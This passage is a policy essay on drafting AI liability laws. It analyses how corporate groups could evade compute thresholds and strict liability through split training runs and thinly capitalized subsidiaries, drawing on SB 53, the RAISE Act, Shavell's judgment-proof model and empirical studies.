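# Drafting AI liability laws against split training runs, shell subsidiaries and developers that cannot pay

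## Liability, corporate entities and training compute: the background

AI developer liability is the legal duty of a company that trains an AI model to pay for harm the model causes. In the United States, ordinary tort law, the mostly court-made rules on compensation for injury, determines when that duty arises. Since 2024, legislators and advocacy groups have proposed statutes that would go further and make developers of the most powerful models liable for catastrophes. Any such statute has to identify who pays, and most of the American proposals do so using the amount of computation that went into a model and a definition of the company behind it. A corporate group can structure its business to avoid meeting these criteria. It can also ensure that the company the statute identifies owns very little.

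### Limited liability and the subsidiary

A corporation is a legal person that owns property, signs contracts and owes its own debts. Under the rule of limited liability, its shareholders do not owe those debts, so they lose only what they invested if the company fails. Defenders of the rule usually argue that it lets strangers put money into a risky business, since few people would buy ten shares in an airline if they could lose their house over a crash.

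A shareholder can itself be a corporation. A company that controls another is its parent, the controlled company is a subsidiary, and limited liability protects the parent just as it protects a small investor. Suppose a parent puts $10 million into a subsidiary that runs a chemical plant, and the plant poisons a town, causing $300 million in damage. The residents can claim everything the subsidiary has, but generally not the parent's other assets or those of a sister company under the same parent. A bank that lends to the subsidiary can anticipate this risk and ask for the parent's guarantee, whereas the residents had no chance to negotiate one before they were harmed.

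Corporate groups form subsidiaries for many ordinary reasons, such as taxes, licences or joint ventures. Courts sometimes set limited liability aside when owners abuse it, which lawyers call veil piercing. A subsidiary becomes a problem when it is thinly capitalized, meaning that its assets are worth far less than the harm its business could foreseeably cause. If a court awards damages greater than those assets, the subsidiary is judgment-proof. It also has less reason to spend on safety beforehand, because it can lose no more than it owns.

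### Strict liability, and the case for applying it to frontier AI

In most American injury suits, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the defendant caused the harm. Courts have long applied strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities. For example, a demolition firm has to pay if its explosives crack a neighbour's wall, even if it handled them perfectly.

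The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wants the same rule for the largest models. In July 2026 it published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The bill would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Its findings cite the traditional grounds for strict liability: the possible harm is grave, reasonable care cannot remove the risk, and a handful of companies profit from taking it. The institute's companion summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), adds that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence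 about design and safety decisions is inside the developer's own laboratory.

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior points out that courts can infer fault from circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. This only partly answers the evidence argument, because a plaintiff who has to prove carelessness needs a settled idea of what a careful developer does during training. That is less settled than what a careful driver does at a red light.

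Ramakrishnan (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a qualified defence of negligence as the main rule for AI. He argues that negligence takes better account than strict liability does of the benefits that developing a powerful model brings to many people who never pay the developer. To make negligence easier to prove, he would let a plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime. This would give victims a good part of the benefit of strict liability. He also warns that the threat of tort liability of any kind discourages developers from investigating and disclosing their own risks, and he concludes that regulation in advance is necessary whichever liability rule applies.

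Supporters of strict liability probably need a statute to get it. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. A statute would settle who wins the lawsuit, but not whether the losing company has enough assets to pay.

### Training compute, fine-tuning and distillation

A model is a large mathematical function that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Training sets the numbers inside that function, its parameters or weights, through an enormous series of small adjustments. Each adjustment is arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations. For a standard language model, engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

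$$\text{compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

A token is a word or part of one. The factor of six comes from using about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6×10^25 operations. The same model would have to train on about 33 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, the figure that recurs in American legislation.

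Developers train models in phases. In pre-training, as Ramakrishnan describes it, the developer uses extremely large data sets that contain much of the text on the internet. The developer then improves the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and with fine-tuning, which is further training on more specialized data. Each phase adds to the total number of operations. Each phase also produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can continue training from there, so it is technically possible for different companies to carry out different phases.

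Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and ability. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the new model can gain much of the stronger model's skill with far less computation than the stronger model needed. Computation used for the stronger model is not counted in the new model's total unless a law requires it.

### Why laws count operations

Legislatures use training compute as a rough proxy for danger because they need a test that works before anything has gone wrong. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes this reasoning fairly explicit. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the key definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training if the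 law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

A count of operations does well on all of these. The developer has to budget for chips anyway, the result is a single number, and a cloud provider's records can help confirm it. A test of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, needs a finished model and much expert argument. The legislature also said in its findings that it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and a high compute threshold is an easy way to do that.

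Governor Gavin Newsom criticized this approach in 2024, when he vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047. That bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* (2024). In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom questioned whether the threshold should depend on cost and computation rather than a system's actual risks. He warned that a law limited to the biggest models could give the public false security, because smaller, specialized models might turn out just as dangerous. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. His concern about smaller models also appears in the findings of AGORA's text, which state that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation.

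Newsom complained that compute measures the wrong thing. Using it in a liability law raises a second difficulty, because the developer decides how to divide the computing operations among training runs and companies.

### The bills and laws

SB 1047 would have exposed developers to lawsuits if their models caused critical harm. The two state laws that followed it, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, impose transparency duties but create no liability for catastrophic harm. They require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

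A large developer that breaks SB 53 faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and does not let private parties sue over violations. Both acts leave existing remedies in place, so an injured person can still bring an ordinary tort claim.

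These transparency laws matter for liability because drafters of liability bills borrow their definitions. The Future of Life Institute's bill uses the same 10^26 figure and a narrower version of the two acts' test for companies under common control. Illinois has become the third state with a transparency law of this kind, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Borrowing the definitions is risky because a company with little reason to reorganize its training to escape a $1 million penalty has a strong reason to do so when the same definitions determine whether it owes billions.

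The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), led by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, pressed for a committee vote in September, as Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

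The act could also affect state liability bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that it would override state laws on catastrophic risk immediately and with no expiry date, while the federal system of private safety assessors would take years to build. ARI also fears that loose drafting could extend the override beyond catastrophic risk. A state that wanted to adopt strict liability would first have to work out whether the override clause allowed it.

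The dates in the table come from JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the federal and model bills' own pages.

| Instrument | Type | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
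| California SB 1047 | State bill with liability for critical harm | Passed in August 2024, vetoed in September 2024 | JURIST |
| California SB 53 | State transparency law | In force since 1 January 2026 | DLA Piper |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | State transparency law | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 | Wiley Rein |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal oversight bill | Introduced in July 2026; in committee when last listed, in September | LegiScan |
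| ARCH Act | Model state bill with strict liability | Published in July 2026; no known introduction in any state | Future of Life Institute |

Other strict liability bills, including two in Rhode Island, have reached state legislatures but not got much further. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) used SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It would have made developers liable, however careful they had been, when a model injured someone other than its user through conduct that would be a tort or a crime if a human adult did it. Developers would have been liable only if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the conduct or could have anticipated it. Senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor, told What's Up Newp (2025) that the legislation was about accidental harm, where a system "misbehaves and does something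 harmful that the user never intended".

A House committee held the bill for further study in February 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025), and a Senate committee did the same with the companion bill in March.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) dropped the compute threshold. It would also let a developer defeat both the new claim and any existing common-law claim by showing that its model met the standard of care for a human in the same job. This could leave some victims worse off than they are now. The bill has been waiting for further study since March 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) closely follows Rhode Island's first version, and its last recorded step is a referral to committee in January 2026.

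Some legislators want to limit developers' liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill from February, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

### A parent, two subsidiaries and $20 billion of harm

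A hypothetical parent company, P, has assets of $200 billion and owns two subsidiaries, S and T, each with assets of $0.5 billion. S pre-trains a model with 6×10^25 operations, and T continues the training with another 5×10^25. The model then causes $20 billion of harm.

S and T together used 1.1×10^26 operations, 10% more than the usual threshold, but neither reached it alone. Their combined assets of $1 billion cover 5% of the harm, leaving victims with $19 billion in uncompensated losses. P could pay for all of the harm with a tenth of its assets, but under limited liability it stands to lose only its investment in S and T.

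These facts contain three ways of avoiding liability. First, the training run is split, so if a law counts each company's operations separately, the model never becomes a frontier model and strict liability never applies. Second, S and T develop the model but P holds the money, so a law that makes "the developer" pay applies only to S and T unless it has a provision that extends liability to P. Third, S and T are thinly capitalized. A court could hold them jointly and severally liable, which lets victims collect the full sum from either one, but this would not increase the total recovered because neither has $20 billion.

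Closing one of these routes leaves the others open. If S had done all the training itself, it would have crossed the threshold, but the victims would have collected only $0.5 billion. If S and T had been independent start-ups, the victims would have had no rich parent company to pursue, and only capital or insurance arranged beforehand could have covered the shortfall. If S had held $30 billion of its own, the victims would not have needed to pursue P, but they would still have needed a law that added the two training runs together.

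The facts don't show why P split the work. P may have wanted to stay under the threshold, or it may have bought T last year and given it the next job that came up. The operations and balance sheets look the same either way, which makes it difficult to apply any rule that depends on proving an intent to evade.

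## Why a developer with few assets takes too little care

Thin capitalization leaves victims unpaid after a catastrophe and also gives S and T less reason to prevent one. Steven Shavell modeled this effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), and economists still build on his model.

### Shavell's model

A company spends an amount $x$ on care. The probability of an accident, $p(x)$, falls as spending rises, though each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction. An accident causes harm $h$. The best level of care for society as a whole minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

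$$x + p(x)\,h$$

Under strict liability, a company with assets $y$ smaller than $h$ can lose only $y$. If it looks only at its average costs, it minimizes a different sum:

$$x + p(x)\,y$$

A company with $0.5 billion in assets has the same financial reason to prevent a $20 billion catastrophe as a $0.5 billion one, because it can lose no more than $0.5 billion in either case.

Suppose that S does all the training itself, and that a precaution costing $50 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. This would reduce expected harm by $100 million a year (0.5% of $20 billion), twice what the precaution costs. But S has only $0.5 billion to lose, so spending the $50 million would reduce its own expected loss by only $2.5 million a year. A company would need at least $10 billion at stake to recover the cost of the precaution.

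Real companies can usually buy safety in smaller or larger amounts. If each additional $50 million halves the remaining risk, the model gives these results:

| Company's assets | Yearly spending on care that minimizes its own costs | Yearly chance of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0 | 1% |
| $7 billion | $0 | 1% |
| $10 billion | $24 million | 0.72% |
| $15 billion | $53 million | 0.48% |
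| $20 billion or more | $74 million | 0.36% |

Shavell proved that this pattern is general. Below some level of assets a company takes no care at all, and above it care rises with assets. In the table the cutoff is about $7.2 billion, because below that even the first dollar spent on care saves the company less than a dollar. A law that made S hold $5 billion instead of $0.5 billion would therefore give victims ten times as much after a catastrophe but would not make one less likely. The cutoff depends on the invented numbers, but in general a modest increase in capital can improve compensation without improving safety.

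Shavell assumed for convenience that care takes effort rather than money. If a company pays for care out of the same assets that victims could claim, the victims bear part of the cost. As Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the economist T. Randolph Beard showed that this acts as a subsidy for care, and a company with few assets might even take too much. The subsidy is tiny when accidents are rare. Victims would otherwise have collected the $50 million that S would spend, but only in the 0.5% of years with a catastrophe, so the subsidy is worth $0.25 million.

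### Strict liability and negligence

Shavell also found that the problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence, which is a drawback for the strict liability bills. A company that takes proper care avoids liability altogether under negligence, but under strict liability, care only lowers its chance of having to pay.

If courts applied a negligence rule and treated the $50 million precaution as proper care, a company that skipped it would have a 1% chance of losing its assets, and one that took it would not be liable. The precaution would then be worth its cost to any company with more than $5 billion in assets, compared with $10 billion under strict liability. Companies between those two figures would take the precaution only under negligence.

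*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later theoretical paper, ranks the two rules the other way when care costs money, so economists have not settled which works better against companies that cannot pay. The ranking does not reverse in the example, because paying for the precaution out of the company's own assets lowers the strict liability cutoff only from $10 billion to $9.95 billion. S's assets are so far below the cutoffs for both rules that neither rule would lead it to take the precaution. The advantage of negligence also shrinks if courts have no settled standard of care for training.

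### More risky activity, and less insurance

A company with few assets also takes on projects it should avoid. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility might choose a coal plant if it had to bear the full risk.

S faces the same choice about whether to train the model at all. Even with the precaution, the project costs society $150 million a year: $50 million for the precaution and $100 million in expected harm. It should go ahead only if its benefits exceed that. S, which skips the precaution, expects to lose 1% of $0.5 billion, or $5 million a year, and will go ahead if it can earn more than that before liability. Safety regulation can force S to take the precaution, but as Shavell points out, it does not correct the decision about whether to train, because a company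 that follows the rules still does not pay for the remaining harm.

Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem either. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 considers insuring against liability of $100,000. About 70% of the premium would go toward losses the person could not have paid anyway. For S the share is 97.5%, since it could never have paid $19.5 billion of the $20 billion. A company in that position has little reason to buy insurance unless a law requires it.

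### Companies that choose to hold little

Shavell's model takes a company's assets as given, but owners can decide how much to leave within victims' reach. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes how New York taxi owners did this in the 1990s, when taxi and livery accidents in the city rose by 41%. A taxi company's most valuable asset was its medallion, a licence worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed so heavily against their medallions that little was left for an injured pedestrian to seize. Owners of large fleets also split them among many small companies, each with two or three medallions.

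In Che and Spier's example, a taxi owner buys a $300 medallion with a secured loan, which the lender can collect before anyone else, and earns another $200 from the business. If a taxi causes $1,000 of harm, the lender takes the medallion and the victim gets $200. If the owner also borrows against the $200 and spends the money, the victim gets nothing.

Che and Spier find a drawback in the obvious remedy, which is to pay victims before lenders. Lenders who rank behind victims charge more interest, so the owner has less to lose in an accident and less reason to be careful. Che and Spier prefer to pay lenders first up to a fixed limit, then victims, then lenders for any debt above the limit.

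The best-known evidence that companies organize themselves to limit their liability comes from *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990), which studied hazards such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. The delay gives a large manufacturer time to hand a hazardous step in production to a small separate firm before the claims arrive. By the time workers fall ill, that firm may have few assets or may have closed.

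Ringleb and Wiggins used regressions to study the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability for such hazards expanded. They linked the changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. Che and Spier report the effect as a 20% increase in the number of small corporations, which Ringleb and Wiggins attributed to large companies outsourcing risky work.

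This evidence is indirect, since small firms enter an industry for many reasons and a count of entrants doesn't show who used to do the work. Other studies are less clear. Che and Spier cite Brooks (2002), who found that oil companies had on the whole brought more of their operations in-house as liability grew. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares American states that adopted strict liability for pollution at different times. Strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of accidental releases, so it deterred companies on average. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes because they were partly protected from liability, but their number had not necessarily grown.

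### What subsidiaries did when their parents gained protection

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, provide stronger evidence, which directly concerns parents and subsidiaries. They used a change in American environmental law that affected some factories but not similar ones. Under the federal Superfund law of 1980, companies responsible for a toxic site can owe the cost of its cleanup. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to, while others required grounds for veil piercing. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests.

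Parents in regions with a broad test therefore gained protection, while parents elsewhere saw little change. About half of the factories were in each group. Akey and Appel compared the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using a federal database in which factories report their emissions of each toxic chemical. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 factories each. Akey and Appel controlled for the parent and the chemical, so they could compare factories owned by the same company in affected and unaffected regions. A change in one parent's business or in the market for one chemical is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

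In the five years after the ruling, affected factories increased their toxic emissions into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others. Akey and Appel focused on ground pollution because Superfund enforcement is concentrated there. The factories also made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes, but did not measurably cut back on cheaper steps such as better record keeping. The effects appeared mainly at less solvent subsidiaries, where a parent's protection matters most. Investors seem to have understood the stakes, since shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the Supreme Court hearing.

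These results fit the first half of Shavell's theory, that protected companies take less care, but don't confirm the second half, because Akey and Appel found no clear change in output or employment. They suggest that cleanup and pollution control are often fixed costs, which do not depend on how much a factory produces. AI developers may be different, because one of their main safety decisions is whether to train a larger model at all.

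The later *Apex Oil* ruling (2008) moved the law in the opposite direction, making it harder for companies to escape some cleanup duties through bankruptcy. Lenders then stood to lose more from a borrower's pollution. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) finds that they charged affected companies more and that those companies polluted less.

An increase of 5% to 9% is meaningful but far from a collapse in safety. Other environmental rules, some of which apply while a site is operating, probably limited the increase. The studies also concern routine pollution, which regulators can measure every year. Nobody can measure a 1% risk of catastrophe that way, so a developer that skimped on safety could go unnoticed for longer.

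### The "death of liability" debate

In 1996 the law professor Lynn LoPucki predicted, in *The Death of Liability*, that thin capitalization would spread to large companies generally. LoPucki compared the liability system to a poker game in which players can win without putting any chips in the pot. The chips are assets that a court can seize. Companies had always been able to keep assets out of reach by mortgaging them or placing them in a different company, but the paperwork was expensive until computers made it cheap. Custom and concern for reputation still held large companies back, but LoPucki expected competition to wear those restraints away.

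Schwarcz's *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* quotes an example from LoPucki in which Exxon sells all its assets to separate entities, leases them back and pays the proceeds to its shareholders. Exxon goes on drilling and shipping oil as before, but it owns nothing that the victims of an oil spill could take.

James White, in *Corporate judgment proofing*, answered LoPucki with data from the accounts of public companies. According to Schwarcz's summary, the typical company held about $1.75 in assets for every dollar it owed, and this ratio had stayed almost constant. Companies with significant secured debt had become less common. Liability insurance coverage did not change significantly between 1981 and 1995, although a company planning to escape its debts would have little use for insurance. White concluded that American companies were choosing not to make themselves judgment-proof,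 but conceded that the data could not rule out LoPucki's prediction for the future.

Schwarcz agreed with White's conclusion for different reasons. A company that sells its assets at a fair price is no poorer, because it now has the cash. It becomes judgment-proof only when it pays the cash out to shareholders, which can bring taxes, bad publicity and legal penalties. An unrelated buyer who knowingly helped would also want compensation for the risk. Schwarcz accepted that this argument is weaker inside a corporate group, where a parent controls both sides of the deal and only the parent has to benefit. There he relied on existing law, including bankruptcy and veil piercing, to discourage the practice.

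White's data are therefore least informative about the arrangement that matters most for AI. As Schwarcz notes, the accounts White used combine a parent with its subsidiaries, so P, S and T would appear as a single healthy business with about $200 billion. White also looked at 22 companies in risky industries and found no significant trend toward more subsidiaries. But P needs only one subsidiary, and the number of subsidiaries does not show how much each one owns.

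White also argued that a company normally needs substantial assets to do enough business to cause a huge loss. Schwarcz replied that a company can do the same damage with leased assets. Schwarcz's reply fits frontier AI well, because a developer can rent its chips from a cloud provider. A company that owns little more than a set of model weights could cause as much harm as one that owns its data centres.

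LoPucki was probably wrong to expect large companies in general to strip themselves of assets. Evidence from New York taxis and American factories suggests that only some companies do so, when the liability is large and a convenient corporate structure is available. A strict liability law for AI catastrophes would create a very large liability for a few companies, whose excellent lawyers could set up such a structure.

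### Whether frontier developers could pay

Trout tested whether today's AI companies are judgment-proof by asking if each could survive a $20 billion judgment, the same amount as the harm in the example. Trout chose that figure as the upper limit of what commercial insurers might cover for one company, not as an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in how lawmakers treat AI insurance, though the paper states that the company did not fund the research.

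Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon pass easily. In mid-2025 each had net assets and yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and their shares were worth trillions. Trout's figures for the startups, most of them from the first half of 2025, are much less reassuring:

| Company | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Imbue | Under $10 million, annualized | About $1 billion |
| Mistral | About $30 million, annualized | About $6 billion |
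| Cohere | About $100 million, annualized | Not given |
| xAI | $100 million, annualized, in December 2024 | $80 billion |
| Scale AI | About $0.9 billion, annualized | About $13 billion |
| Anthropic | About $2 billion, annualized | About $60 billion |
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion in 2024; $13 billion projected for 2025 | $300 billion |

Trout concluded that a $20 billion judgment could plausibly bankrupt many of the startups. Their main assets were software, expertise and staff, which lose much of their value when a company fails and its engineers leave. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 and would have needed to raise money to pay such a judgment. Trout thought that OpenAI and Anthropic might raise enough if investors stayed calm, but that a rush to sell could push OpenAI into bankruptcy.

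A high valuation is weak protection because it reflects the profits investors expect, and a catastrophe could destroy those expectations just when the company needs money to pay damages.

Trout considered xAI more likely than the other startups to be able to pay, partly because it was backed by Elon Musk, whose fortune was about $374 billion. This is the least convincing part of the test. Musk would not owe xAI's debts, so his wealth would help victims only if he chose to contribute or a court pierced the corporate veil. Trout's other reason was xAI's supercomputer, whose chips were worth roughly $4 billion. Trout could not establish that xAI owned the chips, and even if it did, they would cover only a fifth of the judgment.

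Trout's revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $15 billion a year, so a $20 billion judgment would equal about sixteen months of their combined sales. Much of that revenue goes on chips, electricity and salaries, which leaves less to pay victims. But both companies were growing very fast. OpenAI's revenue rose about eighteenfold between 2022 and 2024, and the company expected it to more than triple in 2025. If growth like that continued, both companies could borrow or raise more against their sales and would be better able to pay a $20 billion judgment than the 2025 figures imply, though the same can't be assumed of smaller developers.

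### Whether the problem is central

Trout had expected a different result from the solvency test, having argued in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that developers were partly judgment-proof and that this was a leading reason to make them buy insurance. The 2025 paper still favours compulsory insurance but concludes that other pressures distort developers' decisions more than limited assets do. Developers are racing for market share. Each one bears the full cost of safety research that also helps its rivals, and one company's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident.

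To support this, Trout argues that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Shavell's model counts only the assets a company has now, but the head of a successful AI company also has future profits, status and control to lose. Having more to lose could make a developer more careful than the model predicts, though the race between AI companies could make it less careful.

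According to Trout, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil takes the opposite view and treats judgment-proofness as the main distortion. Weil would have insurance start paying only after a developer has exhausted its assets. The developer would still lose everything it owns in a catastrophe, so insurance would not weaken its reason to be careful. The premium would also make it bear some of the cost of harm beyond its assets.

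Much of this disagreement depends on the size of the catastrophe being considered. Trout set the threshold at $20 billion because insurers could cover that much, and a large technology company could pay it. Weil's earlier work, as Trout noted in 2024, deals with existential risks, for which no company could pay. Between these extremes, even P would be partly judgment-proof. If the catastrophe caused $1 trillion of harm, the $50 million precaution would save $5 billion a year in expected harm, and P, with $200 billion to lose, would bear $1 billion of that. P would still buy the precaution, but it would refuse an equally effective one that cost $2 billion.

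Trout's intuition about Altman and Musk is also more persuasive for some decisions than for others. An extra $20 billion at stake might not change whether a company stays in the race, but it could change whether the company pays for a particular set of tests, which is closer to the kind of decision Akey and Appel saw factories change.

### A rich parent with a poor subsidiary

Trout's solvency test also measures whole corporate groups, as White's data did. Alphabet's assets help victims only if Alphabet, or a subsidiary with enough money, owes the damages. P would pass the test, but S would fail it.

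P therefore saves $145 million a year by putting the project in S. If P trained the model itself, it would take the $50 million precaution and face $100 million a year in expected damages, for a total of $150 million. If S trains it and skips the precaution, the group's expected loss is $5 million. Victims, whom P would have compensated in full, now face $195 million a year in uncompensated expected losses. Their loss exceeds P's saving by $50 million, which is wasted because the precaution would have prevented $100 million of harm at half that cost.

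P might still pay voluntarily to protect its name. White pointed to well-known companies that had paid for their subsidiaries' disasters, including Union Carbide after the Bhopal gas leak and Exxon after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. A parent with a consumer business and nervous customers might well do the same. But it would decide after the catastrophe, when it knew the size of the bill, and the victims could hold it only to promises it had already made.

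## Counting compute across related training runs

P can also try to avoid strict liability by dividing the work, as in the original example, where S used 6×10^25 operations and T another 5×10^25. If neither company counts as a frontier developer, the victims must prove negligence.

Statutes often don't separate the number of operations that count toward the model from the number a company must have used itself before the law treats it as the developer. A law can count every operation toward the model and still treat neither S nor T as the developer, because neither used enough on its own.

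### The counting rule and the "person has used" test

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define a frontier model as a foundation model (a broad, general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the total includes compute for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 2026 text that replaced the original act, has the same rule.

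The rule stops a single developer from pre-training with 9×10^25 operations and treating everything afterwards as a separate, smaller project. This matters more now because developers rely much more on later phases of training. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*.

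The rule also seems to count work by other companies, because it does not specify who must have carried out "the original training run". When T modifies S's model, T's total is S's 6×10^25 operations plus its own 5×10^25, which makes T's version a frontier model. S's version is not a frontier model, because S did not apply the later modification.

The definition of "frontier developer" then undoes much of this. It covers a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", but only if "the person has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. T trained a frontier model but used only 5×10^25 operations, and S used only 6×10^25. On the most natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, even though together they produced a frontier model.

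The "person has used" test has a sensible purpose, which is to spare small companies that build on large models. Suppose a start-up downloads a free model that took 2×10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. Without the test, the start-up would be a frontier developer after contributing about one part in 20,000 of the compute. But the test also excludes T, which contributed 45%.

Victims could argue that T "used" S's computing power by building on S's weights. SB 53's wording gives this argument some support, since a developer must have used enough compute to meet the specifications for a frontier model, and those specifications include the original run. Courts must also interpret the law liberally in light of its purposes. But the same argument would make the start-up a frontier developer, so a court would probably hesitate to accept it.

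Another argument rests on the words "intends to use". If S had planned and budgeted for the whole run, and P moved the last part to T only when its lawyers noticed the total, S would have been a frontier developer from the day it started. The argument fails if P planned the split from the beginning, because S then never intended to use more than its own share.

S and T also have a good argument from the rest of each act. Both acts add up revenue across a corporate group, defining a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Neither act does the same for compute, and courts often treat such a difference as deliberate.

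### Whether S and T are "acting in concert"

New York's act could also reach S and T through its definition of "person", which includes any "group of persons acting in concert". If S and T form such a group, the group is a single person that has used 1.1×10^26 operations, and it passes the test.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contained the same phrase, but SB 53 does not. SB 53's list of definitions has no entry for "person", which Counsel Stack's copy of the codified section confirms. A California court would have to rely on the word's ordinary meaning and the state's general rules for reading statutes. California's codes commonly provide that the singular includes the plural, so "a person" might mean two persons who used the compute together. That is a weaker basis than an express clause, especially since the legislature had passed the express words a year earlier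 and then left them out of SB 53.

The New York act does not define "acting in concert" either. In tort law, people act in concert when they carry out a common plan. S and T would have trouble denying that they had a common plan if S handed over unfinished weights on instructions from their shared parent.

Companies with no common owner raise harder cases. An independent laboratory might license its weights to T for a fee, knowing that T would continue the training. Any commercial contract involves some cooperation, so a court is unlikely to treat every licensor and customer as one person. The court might look at who designed the overall training plan, or whether the laboratory takes a share of the finished model's revenue. If the laboratory publishes its weights and T downloads them, there is no common plan.

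Even if the phrase applies, it establishes only that the act covers the group, not which member must file reports or pay penalties. That is inconvenient in a transparency law, but it would be a serious omission in a liability law, because a "group of persons" has no assets of its own with which to pay damages. The drafters would also have to make its members jointly and severally liable.

### The same facts under other rules

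SB 1047 defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

T's 5×10^25 operations exceeded the fine-tuning limit, but that limit applied only if the original model was already covered, and S's was not. T's work also fell outside SB 1047's definition of "fine-tuning", which was limited to covered models and their derivatives. This might have helped the victims, because T's work was then arguably just more training, and the finished model took 1.1×10^26 operations. The victims would still have needed the "acting in concert" clause, because a developer had to train the model with enough compute itself.

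The cost condition would have been another obstacle. Suppose a rented chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. S's share of the training then costs about $83 million and T's about $69 million, so the total of $153 million exceeds $100 million only if a court adds the two together. If the price of computing halves, the whole project costs $76 million and falls outside the bill even if one company does all of it. The condition in effect raises the compute threshold as chips get cheaper:

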